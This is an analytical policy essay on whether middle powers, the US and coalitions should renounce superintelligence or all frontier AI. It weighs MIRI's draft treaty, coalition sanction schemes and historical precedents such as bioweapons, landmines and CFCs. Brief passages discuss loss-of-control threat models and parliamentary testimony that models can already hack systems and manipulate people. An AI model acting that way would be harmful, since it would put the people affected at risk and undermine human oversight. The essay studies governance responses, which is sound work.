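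### Giving up superintelligence or giving up every frontier model

A middle power that banned only superintelligence could still pursue nearly every option in this debate. It could join a coalition, host training runs and sell its own models, as long as all the models involved stayed below the superintelligence threshold. It would give up building superintelligence itself, the step that matters most in Leicht's worst case, where a country is at the mercy of whoever owns the best system.

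That loss would be serious only if the coalition could have built a superintelligence in time, people could control it, and the United States would have refused to share its own. If nobody could control it, the coalition would have lost nothing by stopping. If the Americans were willing to share, a country could buy access unless it had also banned the use of superintelligence, as ControlAI's British draft would. Under that ban, people in Britain would have to do without new medicines that others had, at least until Parliament changed the law.

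A ban on all frontier models would cause more immediate losses. Britain would lose the frontier work that Google DeepMind does in London. France would limit how far Mistral could grow. Canada might have to restrict LawZero, because its model would have to keep pace with the agents it checks. All three countries would find it harder to keep people who understand frontier models well enough to test imported ones. The ban would change very little for a country such as Portugal, which has no frontier developer and no plan to attract one.

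Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the Oxford blueprint and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. He can hold both positions as long as the best models fall short of superintelligence. If the leading developers reached it before scientists agreed it was safe, the joint project would have to stop following them or break the prohibition.

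## What one country's abstention could change abroad

Few middle powers have a developer that might build superintelligence, so a ban in one of them would remove almost no danger by itself. Even an American ban, which would stop most of the leading companies, would delay superintelligence by only months unless China also changed course. Supporters of a national ban therefore need to show that it would prompt other countries to act.

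A ban might make a country more credible when it asked others to stop. It might also help to establish a norm, or give other governments a group to join. A few countries, such as the Netherlands, make things that AI companies cannot do without, so they could pressure the leaders as well as ask them to stop.

### Asking others to stop

If a government asks its rivals not to build superintelligence while its own companies are trying to, it seems to want a head start. Chinese experts already see American calls for a slowdown as attempts to contain China. An American ban would weaken that suspicion, because a government that only wanted to win would be unlikely to close its own leading projects.

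A British ban would strengthen a British request to Washington much less. American politicians who reject a halt talk about China, so proof of Britain's sincerity would not answer their objection. At the United Nations in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, Aguirre (2026) reported in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute.

A ban could matter more between middle powers. The European Union is paying for five AI gigafactories. If it asked India to renounce superintelligence, Indian officials could reasonably ask what the gigafactories were for, and a European ban would be a good answer. A ban would also be more convincing from a country with more to lose. Britain would risk losing some of Google DeepMind's work, so other governments would have more reason to believe that Britain took the danger seriously than if Portugal passed the same law.

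### Whether others would follow

A norm is a shared expectation about how states behave, and a state that breaks one loses some reputation or trade. One country's law can start a norm if others are waiting for somebody to go first. Suppose Norway would ban superintelligence even if no other country had, Canada would do so once one other country had, Spain once two had, and Kenya once three had. All four would end up with bans, but if Norway decided against a ban, none of them would.

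This is the best argument for a unilateral ban by a small country, but it depends on how many other bans each government wants to see first. If Canada also wanted to see two, Norway would remain alone. The United States and China would eventually have to adopt bans as well, and neither has suggested that it would follow Norway.

A norm also needs to be fairly clear about what it forbids. A country that copied the British draft would forbid AI that could defeat its security forces, while one that copied the American summary might forbid AGI. Two governments could then agree to forbid superintelligence but disagree about whether a particular model broke the rule.

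Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any government that understood the threat would want a treaty and help to enforce it, since no leader wants to die. They make this case in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that a reckless state might still gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

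In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for the worst outcome was 5%, so a leader who believed the typical expert would be in the position that Yudkowsky and Soares concede is dangerous. They think the true risk is far higher, and they may be right, but a norm that relied only on fear would work only if leaders agreed with them.

### The countries already working together

Some governments have started to act together, though not by abstaining. On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). (Aguirre counts 22 countries, but the 22 signatures include two from Finland and one from the Commission.) Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya were among the signatories. The original list did not include the United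 States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model and governments to share reports of serious incidents, but no signatory promised to forgo building any AI system. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI passed certain capability levels.

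Seven weeks later, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands made more detailed commitments in Paris, together with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and other companies. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, and to publishing evaluation results that are not sensitive. The declaration opens by affirming a shared interest in *building* advanced AI.

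Only five of the 20 September countries signed in Paris. That may reflect who attended, and both documents remain open to other countries. But if it is hard to get governments to agree on testing, a ban will be harder. Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands could still use these meetings to recruit support for a ban, and the institution they proposed in September could later serve a stricter agreement. Aguirre wants each country to do more at home now, by halting recursive self-improvement and shutting out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

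### Pressure through chips and markets

According to MIRI, the makers of AI chips rely on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the three main suppliers of the fast memory the chips need. These countries could refuse to sell to anyone trying to build superintelligence.

The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines from other countries without banning anything at home, and a ban at home would not cut off anyone's supplies. But the two policies support each other. If the Netherlands withheld machines while funding its own frontier models, the US government would call it protectionism. A Dutch government that had given up superintelligence could argue more convincingly that its motive was safety.

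The pressure would work slowly. If ASML refused to sell its machines, this would limit future chip production, but existing data centers would keep running. MIRI expects a country without new supplies to lose its useful chips gradually as they wear out and become obsolete. If superintelligence were two years away, that would probably be too late. The suppliers are also vulnerable to pressure from the United States. ASML makes some essential parts in California, and Taiwan could hardly refuse chips to the United States while relying on it for defence against China.

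*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes middle powers as also being customers, whose markets and regulations give them some influence over how companies deploy models and what those companies have to prove. It also reports Anton Leicht's objection that using such rules to restrain frontier development was always marginal and has become counterproductive. He is probably right about a single country such as Norway, which needs AI more than AI companies need Norwegian customers. His objection is less clearly right for a market the size of the European Union, and even less so for several such markets acting together.

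### A coalition without the superpowers

A group of researchers has proposed that middle powers do this under a binding agreement designed to work at first without American or Chinese consent. The proposal follows from their earlier model of what would happen if governments failed to cooperate.

In that model, the superpowers heavily sponsor a race to superintelligence, which ends in one of three ways. One superpower gains a decisive advantage over everybody else, people lose control of AI, or a country that is falling behind attacks the leader and starts a major war. The researchers assume that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. If progress stalls before then, they find the future much harder to predict.

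Middle powers do badly in all three endings. They cannot individually win the race or stop it, so the researchers expect many to ally with a superpower and hope it respects their independence afterwards. The researchers call this the "Vassal's Wager". For it to succeed, the superpower has to win, keep control of its AI, avoid a terrible war and then treat its powerless ally well. If each of these four steps had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the wager would succeed about 24% of the time. Tom Davidson's plan for Forethought, which would trade help for guarantees, is a careful version of this wager.

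I am less sure than the researchers that a lead can only grow, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite having far less compute. But even without that assumption, betting on an ally looks unwise, because a country that has already helped its ally win has little left to bargain with.

The proposed agreement has four main parts:

- *Trade restrictions.* Members would control exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members.
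- *Rising penalties.* As an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation.
- *Self-defence.* Members would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack, and could claim a right to respond with force in extreme cases.
- *Acting together.* The agreement would fix the red lines and the penalty for each in advance. All members would respond at once, so that no single country took all of the retaliation.

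Members would also accept a system for verifying that nobody was building superintelligence. The researchers suggest using the relevant articles of MIRI's draft for this. The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, a country could show its willingness by signing, without giving up much or antagonising a superpower.

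The researchers expect growth in membership to encourage further growth, because each new member would enlarge the protected market and increase the disadvantage of staying outside it. Eventually a superpower could badly weaken its rival by joining, and the last holdout would face isolation from the rest of the world.

The population requirement would be harder to meet than the economic one. The European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada produce about a quarter of the world's output but have only about 8% of its people. They would easily pass both thresholds if India joined, but otherwise they would need something like Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together. The 20 countries that signed the September statement have roughly 15% of the world's output and 6% of its population. India's decision could therefore determine whether the agreement took effect, and its government would know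 that it could ask for a lot in return for joining.

Members would also face a serious disadvantage from the first day. All the leading models come from the United States and China, so restrictions on AI from non-members could cut members off from the best systems available. Washington cut off their access for 18 days in June, but this self-imposed loss might last for years.

### American pressure on one member at a time

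The most serious objection in the online discussion of the proposal was that the United States could press coalition members separately and make early defection attractive to each, rather than fight the whole coalition. The critic who raised it added that China has its own methods.

Estonia and Latvia, which both signed the September statement, depend on American help to deter Russia. If Washington offered to keep its troops in the Baltic region on condition that the two countries withdrew from the agreement, their governments would have to weigh the familiar danger from Russia against a danger from AI that has never happened. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), argues more generally that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will deepen their dependence.

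One of the researchers accepted the point and said the first version of the proposal had not dealt with it. Very heavy penalties for defectors might help, but more fundamentally, members would need to be deeply convinced of the danger, including the danger of living permanently under an American or Chinese superintelligence. A government would be hard to bribe if it thought the best it could expect from superintelligence was the dismantling of its own state.

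Conviction would be a better way to hold a coalition together than heavy penalties. Penalties would keep members in, but they would also make hesitant governments less likely to sign. Conviction would avoid that drawback, but the September and Paris texts show that governments want both safer AI and more of it, which is far from the conviction the plan requires.

The critic also argued that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The researcher replied that the harsher measures exist for this reason. Sanctions could slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared to deter them by military means, and the researcher thought this had a good chance of working.

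This seems much too hopeful. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and few likely members have nuclear weapons. Britain and France do, but it is hard to imagine either threatening the United States over a data center. Such a threat would also raise the chance of a major war, one of the three outcomes the coalition is meant to prevent. The economic part of the plan is more credible if it starts early.

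### The agreement drafted at MIRI

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement that starts instead with the United States and China, which would lead a coalition that other countries join. The two would form an executive council that decides unanimously. A technical body under the council would track chips, monitor training and update the rules. In an emergency, the technical body could tighten a limit for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

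The draft sets these limits on training:

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring required |
| More than 10^23 in post-training | Prohibited |
| More than 10^24 in total | Prohibited |

The upper limit on training compute is about a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 used, and a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the American bill. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The technical body could authorise some specialised training, for example in medicine.

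A developer planning a run between the limits would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. According to MIRI, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site, and the technical body could halt it if something looked alarming.

To enforce these rules, members would move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. A 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is about as large as a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would have to run continuously for about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Members would also monitor chip factories and approve sales of new chips.

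The restrictions on research are more controversial. Scher and colleagues want them because better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on operations, usually gradually but sometimes suddenly. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given ability to about a seventh, which they equate to around two years of ordinary progress. Members would therefore prohibit or supervise research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips, but allow work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

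The restrictions would be a moratorium, lasting until conditions were safe, perhaps for decades. Before it ended, Scher and colleagues would want researchers to have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and to agree on methods that work for superintelligence. A state could leave earlier with 12 months' notice, but it would have to help make sure that it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

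Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse their new powers over researchers, though they think a private company with its own superintelligence would be a worse threat to freedom. They admit that the political will does not exist.

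They propose to build it in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits, test verification methods together and bring in other countries. The emergency channel under discussion in November would be an early step. But Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed on nothing significant when they met in Shenzhen that month, according to The Straits Times.

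MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that bitter rivals can cooperate against a common threat, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany and Chinese Communists and Nationalists did against Japan. These examples are encouraging, but both alliances formed only after an attack, the first after Germany invaded the Soviet Union and the second after Japan seized Manchuria. The MIRI draft would work only if governments acted before an attack, since by MIRI's account nobody would recover from one. MIRI replies that the threat will become clearer with time, and the security breaches of 2026 may have made it slightly clearer.

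The delay has also made the draft less adequate. Scher and colleagues wrote that if existing AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests, but does not prove, that AI was by then speeding up the company's research considerably. By Scher and colleagues' own reasoning, an agreement that left the use of every December 2026 model unrestricted might no longer be enough.

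### Why MIRI thinks the leader cannot stop alone

MIRI describes a halt by the leading country alone as "most likely insufficient", because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. The most cautious developers would slow down while the least cautious continued. Some researchers might also move to countries that were still building.

Scher and colleagues estimate that China would need about six months to catch up, assuming the United States stopped and did nothing else. The United States could also use its control over chip designs to slow others, as the American bill proposes, which might lengthen the delay. But Washington already restricts China's access to chips, and Chinese models have still stayed close behind American ones.

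Scher and colleagues argue that even an agreement between the United States and China would fail without wider enforcement, because the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. Such an agreement would give a middle power's ban a use that it lacks today. Companies in France, Britain or South Korea would be among the closest developers remaining, and laws already in force there would help the agreement to hold.

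MIRI wants to attract other countries with access to shared computing clusters and technical help, and to penalise those that stay out by denying them chips and banning their AI services. It cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as precedents, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. The world has survived that failure, whereas MIRI believes that a single uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would be fatal. Its better argument is that advanced chips come from so few suppliers that a coalition including China, the United States and their allies could keep almost anyone else from making them.

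### Whether others could believe the promise

A promise to abstain will influence other governments only if they believe it. Portugal's would be easy to check, because it has few large clusters of chips. The United States has millions of chips doing work that a ban on superintelligence would allow, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as where they were. The easiest promises to verify therefore tend to come from countries whose abstention matters least.

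Under the MIRI draft, governments would trace chips through sales records and electricity use, and inspectors would have physical access to the chips because remote checks are not yet reliable. Members with credible concerns could demand an inspection within 24 hours. Inspectors would also interview researchers, and the agreement would protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which would make the interviews more practical.

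A national ban would provide much less. ControlAI's British draft includes inspections and records of who uses large amounts of compute. But the inspectors would answer to British ministers, and a foreign government would have to take Britain's word for what they found. Britain could improve on this before any treaty by publishing a register of its large clusters and inviting foreign inspectors to visit them.

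Middle powers might also help the United States and China check each other's compliance. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) compares South Korea, Singapore and India, and argues that technologically capable states can mediate and certify when great powers cannot verify each other's commitments. A country that had renounced superintelligence would be a more neutral inspector because it would have no project of its own to protect. But it would still need people who understood frontier models, and a ban on all frontier work would make them harder to keep. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would continue to rely on their own inspectors and intelligence services, so a broker would provide an additional check.

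### A ban now, or a promise with conditions

A domestic ban could prepare for a treaty. Every member of the MIRI agreement would need an agency to enforce the restrictions on research. Inspectors, a register of chips and a tested legal definition would also be useful before negotiations finished. But a government could set all of this up without an unconditional ban. It could pass a law that began monitoring at once and prohibited superintelligence only when enough other states were bound.

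The middle-power proposal relies on a condition of this kind, as does Leahy and Alfour's idea of waiting for a critical mass. In the earlier example, an agreement that took effect once Norway, Canada, Spain and Kenya had all signed would bring in all four without any of them having to go first. But the conditions must be compatible. If the United States would stop only after China had, and China only after the United States had, both could pass sincere laws that never took effect.

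For the United States, a well-designed conditional halt would probably work better than an immediate ban. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side mainly needs assurance that the other will stop too. The United States could provide that assurance by offering to halt on the same day as China, with inspections. If the United States halted first, China would already have what it wanted and would have less reason to accept inspectors.

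The choice between a conditional and an unconditional ban matters less for a middle power. Canada has no superintelligence project to trade away, so a condition would protect little if the ban covered only superintelligence. An unconditional ban would have the advantage of taking effect before Canadian companies came to depend on frontier work. MIRI expects companies in countries outside an agreement to lobby against joining it, since they would collect the profits of building superintelligence while everyone shared the danger. France, for example, would find it harder to join a treaty in 2030 if Mistral had become one of its largest employers.

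## Countries that gave up a dangerous technology

Governments have given up dangerous technologies both alone and by treaty. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs around 1990. Most of the world agreed to ban landmines in 1997. From 1987 onwards, one country after another stopped making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These cases can help explain why governments stop and what their rivals do next, but they don't show how often such attempts fail, because they are famous for having succeeded.

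### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whether or not anyone else did. It would limit its research to defensive work such as immunisation, and the Defense Department would recommend how to dispose of existing stocks. His *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, renounced only the first use of chemical weapons, so the country could keep them for retaliation.

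Nixon's stated reason for giving up biological weapons was that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics. That danger may not have been the main motive. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the talk of global plagues a red herring, because none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. The reviewer finds it more plausible that American planners feared poor countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap answer to nuclear ones. If so, the United States gave up a weapon that it hardly needed and had good reason to keep from other countries.

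Nixon's announcement helped produce a treaty. Britain had drafted a ban on biological warfare, and Nixon noted in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* that only Canada had supported it until then. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors.

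The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to build it to between 1969 and 1971, when the United States was ending its own programme. The Soviet documents are still secret, so this account relies heavily on interviews with people who worked in the programme. Soviet biology had fallen behind because the government had suppressed genetics for decades, and leading scientists wanted money to catch up. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov supposedly said, "Offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American threats and probably helped convince generals that the United States was still developing such weapons. Nixon's public promise to stop does not seem to have reassured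 them.

Much of the Soviet work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as part of the civilian biotechnology industry. The programme's full extent became known only in the 1990s, after insiders had defected (Chas 2022). Nixon had been too confident in saying that renunciation would not leave the United States open to surprise by an enemy that cheated, since the Soviet programme broke the convention for nearly 20 years. But the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so the cheating did it little harm. A country that had given up superintelligence might have no comparable deterrent if a rival secretly built it.

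### Nuclear weapons in South Africa and Sweden

South Africa's white minority government decided in 1978 to build a few nuclear weapons, mainly because it felt threatened by Cuban troops and Soviet influence in nearby Angola. By 1989 it had six bombs and was working on a seventh. According to *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (van Wyk and Möser, 2019), the government did not plan to use them in war. If an enemy threatened South Africa's territory, the government would reveal the bombs privately to the United States and other countries, then publicly if that failed. It hoped this would push Washington to intervene.

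The threat then receded as Cuba agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its 50,000 troops from Angola, neighbouring Namibia moved towards independence, and the Soviet Union weakened. *South Africa's Nuclear Programme and the Cold War* concludes that these changes made the deterrent obsolete. F.W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, had the bombs dismantled, and South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk's account, in Gulf News' *South Africa*, is that the weapons had no value in border wars and that using them against neighbouring countries was too appalling to contemplate.

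De Klerk may have had other motives. South Africa was under heavy sanctions and wanted to end its isolation. Some historians also suspect that the government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, which was likely to win a free election. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001), which draws on dozens of interviews with policymakers, argues that security only partly explains why South Africa built the bombs in the first place, because the threat it faced was remote.

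Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme before it had a bomb. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) recounts that the country's leaders planned early in the Cold War to acquire one, but that by the 1960s Sweden was a leader of the disarmament movement. The government prohibited weapons research but allowed research on defence against nuclear attack. Because the two kinds of research overlap so much, Bergenäs finds it hard to say exactly when the weapons programme ended, although it was over by 1968. A government that banned work on superintelligence but funded research on defending against it would face the same difficulty.

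Sweden was not in NATO at the time, but many of its strategists assumed that American nuclear weapons would protect it anyway. RAND's *Sweden Without the Bomb* calls this logic "most astonishing". Sweden has since joined the alliance, but OSW, a Polish research institute, reports that contributors to the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* have called for a new debate about Swedish nuclear weapons, partly because American security policy has become unpredictable. A middle power that gave up frontier AI because it could buy American models would be in a similar position. Its politicians might reconsider that choice whenever Washington restricted access, as it did in June 2026.

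### Landmines

Canada and other small and medium-sized countries negotiated the landmine treaty without waiting for the great powers. It opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997, and 122 countries signed within two days, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty bans its members from making, using, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines. By 2025 it had 166 members, but the United States, Russia, China and India had never joined.

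The Mine Ban Treaty still seems to have influenced the United States. Successive presidents kept the option of using mines in Korea, yet between 2002 and 2024 American forces used banned mines only once, in Afghanistan, and the government made no new ones. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). This is encouraging for middle powers that hope to start a norm against superintelligence. But the restraint was a policy that later governments could reverse. President Biden sent banned mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 the Trump administration lifted the geographic limits on their use.

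Five members close to Russia have also left: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, and Finland and Poland in early 2026. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The treaty required them to give only six months' notice. It does not let a country withdraw during an armed conflict, so Ukraine instead declared the treaty "suspended", which the other members say is not allowed. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

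Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest number since 2020. The withdrawals cannot explain this rise, since the first took effect only that December. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes it mainly to Myanmar and Syria. Landmine Monitor (2025) found that Myanmar and Russia were using mines extensively. These two countries, the heaviest users, never joined the treaty, and some of the members with most to fear from them have left it.

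### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before a treaty limited their use. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

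Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first required members to halve their use of CFCs, and later versions required them to stop almost completely. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries had more time to comply, and richer ones helped pay their costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the chemicals the protocol covers has fallen by about 99%.

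Existing substitutes only partly explain the protocol's success. Manufacturers had other propellants for spray cans, but good replacements for the refrigerants were not ready in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for them when regulation looked unlikely and resumed it when limits seemed to be coming, so the prospect of a ban helped to create the substitutes. Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments later had to restrict them too.

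### How frontier AI compares

| | Military value | Commercial value | Ease of detecting cheating | Substitutes | Danger to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (US) | Low, given its nuclear weapons | Almost none | Very low | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Accidents and epidemics |
| South Africa's bombs | Low by 1989 | None | Low | A peace settlement | Mainly retaliation and isolation |
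| Landmines | High for countries bordering Russia | Small | High once someone uses them, low in storage | Partial | Injuries to its own soldiers and civilians |
| CFCs | Small | Large | High | Good, after some years | Shared by everyone |
| Frontier AI | High and rising | Very large | Mixed | Weaker AI, for many purposes | Shared by everyone if people lose control |

None of these countries gave up something it considered vital to both its defence and its economy, so an American halt to all frontier AI would have no precedent among them. A middle power without a leading developer would be closer to Sweden, which gave up a weapon it had never built. So would the United States if it banned only superintelligence.

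Cheating on CFCs was easy to catch because the gases escape into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. No equivalent test exists for an AI training run. In 1977 the Soviet Union spotted a nuclear test site that South Africa was building in the Kalahari Desert and alerted the United States, but South Africa still built its bombs in secret. The Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat is a closer parallel to a secret AI project because it hid military work among similar-looking civilian work.

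Weaker AI could replace superintelligence for many commercial uses, and a ban might encourage companies to develop safer designs, as limits on CFCs encouraged DuPont to develop substitutes. It is harder to think of a substitute for a decisive military advantage, if superintelligence would provide one. The United States could give up biological weapons partly because it already had nuclear weapons, which were more powerful.

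Governments do not always give up a technology that endangers their own people. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, caught plague during an experiment, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died. According to Zilinskas, officials moved the institute to an island because they concluded that it had endangered the city. The programme continued, and in 1979 an anthrax leak from another Soviet facility killed more than 60 people. Governments may likewise respond to AI accidents by trying to contain the work instead of ending it.

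CFCs are a more hopeful precedent, because they threatened the countries that made them and those countries stopped. But every tonne a country did not release reduced the damage a little, and American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost even if the United States acted alone. Superintelligence is different because a single remaining developer could cause the entire catastrophe.

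### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Politicians and researchers most often compare AI to nuclear weapons. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", after the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misguiding policy. She thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: who has command, what safety means, and the Manhattan Project label itself.

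Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy partly useful for thinking about command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly make a decision that affects millions of people. But a launch does its damage directly, whereas the harm from a released model can come later, when people misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful, adaptable tool.

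This makes South Africa a weaker precedent for AI. De Klerk's government owned its six bombs and could dismantle them, whereas a government forgoing frontier AI would mostly be restricting private companies, and it could not collect every copy of a model whose weights were already public. The CFC case is a better guide to restricting companies, because governments had to limit a product that private firms were selling at a profit.

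Gibbons's criticism weakens comparisons of why governments give up a technology less. South Africa's sense of threat and Sweden's reliance on American protection would matter whether the technology was a bomb or a computer program. The difficulty of telling permitted work from forbidden work also applies to AI, where it is probably greater. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) draws another lesson from nuclear history, that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Nixon's renunciation fits that order because the domestic decision came before the treaty, but the treaty did not stop the programme of the most important rival, the Soviet Union.

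In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze warns that people who look to the past in uncertain times tend to find stories with reassuring endings. The warning applies to the four cases here, in which the world had time to correct its mistakes. Soviet cheating did not lead to a biological war, and governments had decades to repair the ozone layer after scientists discovered the damage. These cases cannot show that the world would have time to correct its mistakes with superintelligence.

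## How frontier risk has entered national AI strategies

As of early December 2026, three and a half years after researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, no state was known to have adopted non-pursuit, even for superintelligence alone. By comparison, the United States restricted CFCs four years after chemists first warned about them.

The warning has had some effect. A government can accept that frontier AI is dangerous, promise to monitor it, or limit what developers may build. Many governments have done one or both of the first two. Canada is a good example of how this happens because Hinton and Bengio both live there, a parliamentary committee has heard evidence about superintelligence, and the government rewrote its national AI strategy in 2026.

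### What the government asked Canadians

In October 2025 the Canadian government held a month-long public consultation on a new AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organisations replied, a record for the department in charge, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, also appointed a task force, whose members wrote 32 reports.

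The Canadian government asked 26 questions under eight headings, such as research and talent, commercialisation, infrastructure and security. It wanted to know how to speed up safe adoption, help Canadian companies grow and build public trust. No heading covered whether to build a technology at all, though someone who thought that nobody should build superintelligence could have said so under "safe AI systems and public trust".

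The department's summary of the replies lists bias, breaches of privacy, job losses and the environmental impact of data centers as safety concerns, and misuse, misinformation and weaknesses in critical infrastructure as security concerns. Neither list includes loss of control, though some respondents may have raised it. Staff used AI models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort about 64,600 answers into common themes, and then checked the results. Sorting answers this way tends to leave out rare concerns, however serious they are.

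Respondents also chose to take part, so they may not resemble Canadians in general. Of the 1,860 who named their sector, 35% worked in information technology. Even so, many were strongly sceptical of generative AI and wanted strict rules with penalties.

### Superintelligence before the ethics committee

The House of Commons ethics committee began its study of AI in September 2025 and was still hearing witnesses in late January 2026. Bourgon and Krueger asked it to support an international halt. On 1 December it heard Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who appeared as executives of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Their essay for ControlAI opposed data center bans.

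According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, Leahy asked Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as a threat that could cause extinction, start negotiating an international ban, and prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil. The last request is for a unilateral commitment, which the better-known researchers had not asked Canada to make.

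Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative MP, raised the usual objection, suggesting that if Canada slowed down, other countries might take the lead and Canada would suffer the consequences. The chair gave Alfour 20 seconds to answer. Alfour said that stopping would not hurt Canada, because no country could control a superintelligence.

That MP, Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, asked how important it was to have public bodies like the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The witnesses thought testing was useful but no longer enough, since models could already hack systems and manipulate people. Lapointe found their evidence "very disturbing" and asked whether countries could avoid the danger by working together.

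Canadian policy roughly settled on her two subjects, a testing institute and worldwide rules. MPs found a domestic ban harder to take up, partly because the committee didn't have time for the longer answer that Hardy's question needed.

### AI for All

The Canadian government published its strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. Its main aim is to get Canadians to use AI. Only 12% of businesses used it in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60% to do so by 2034, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

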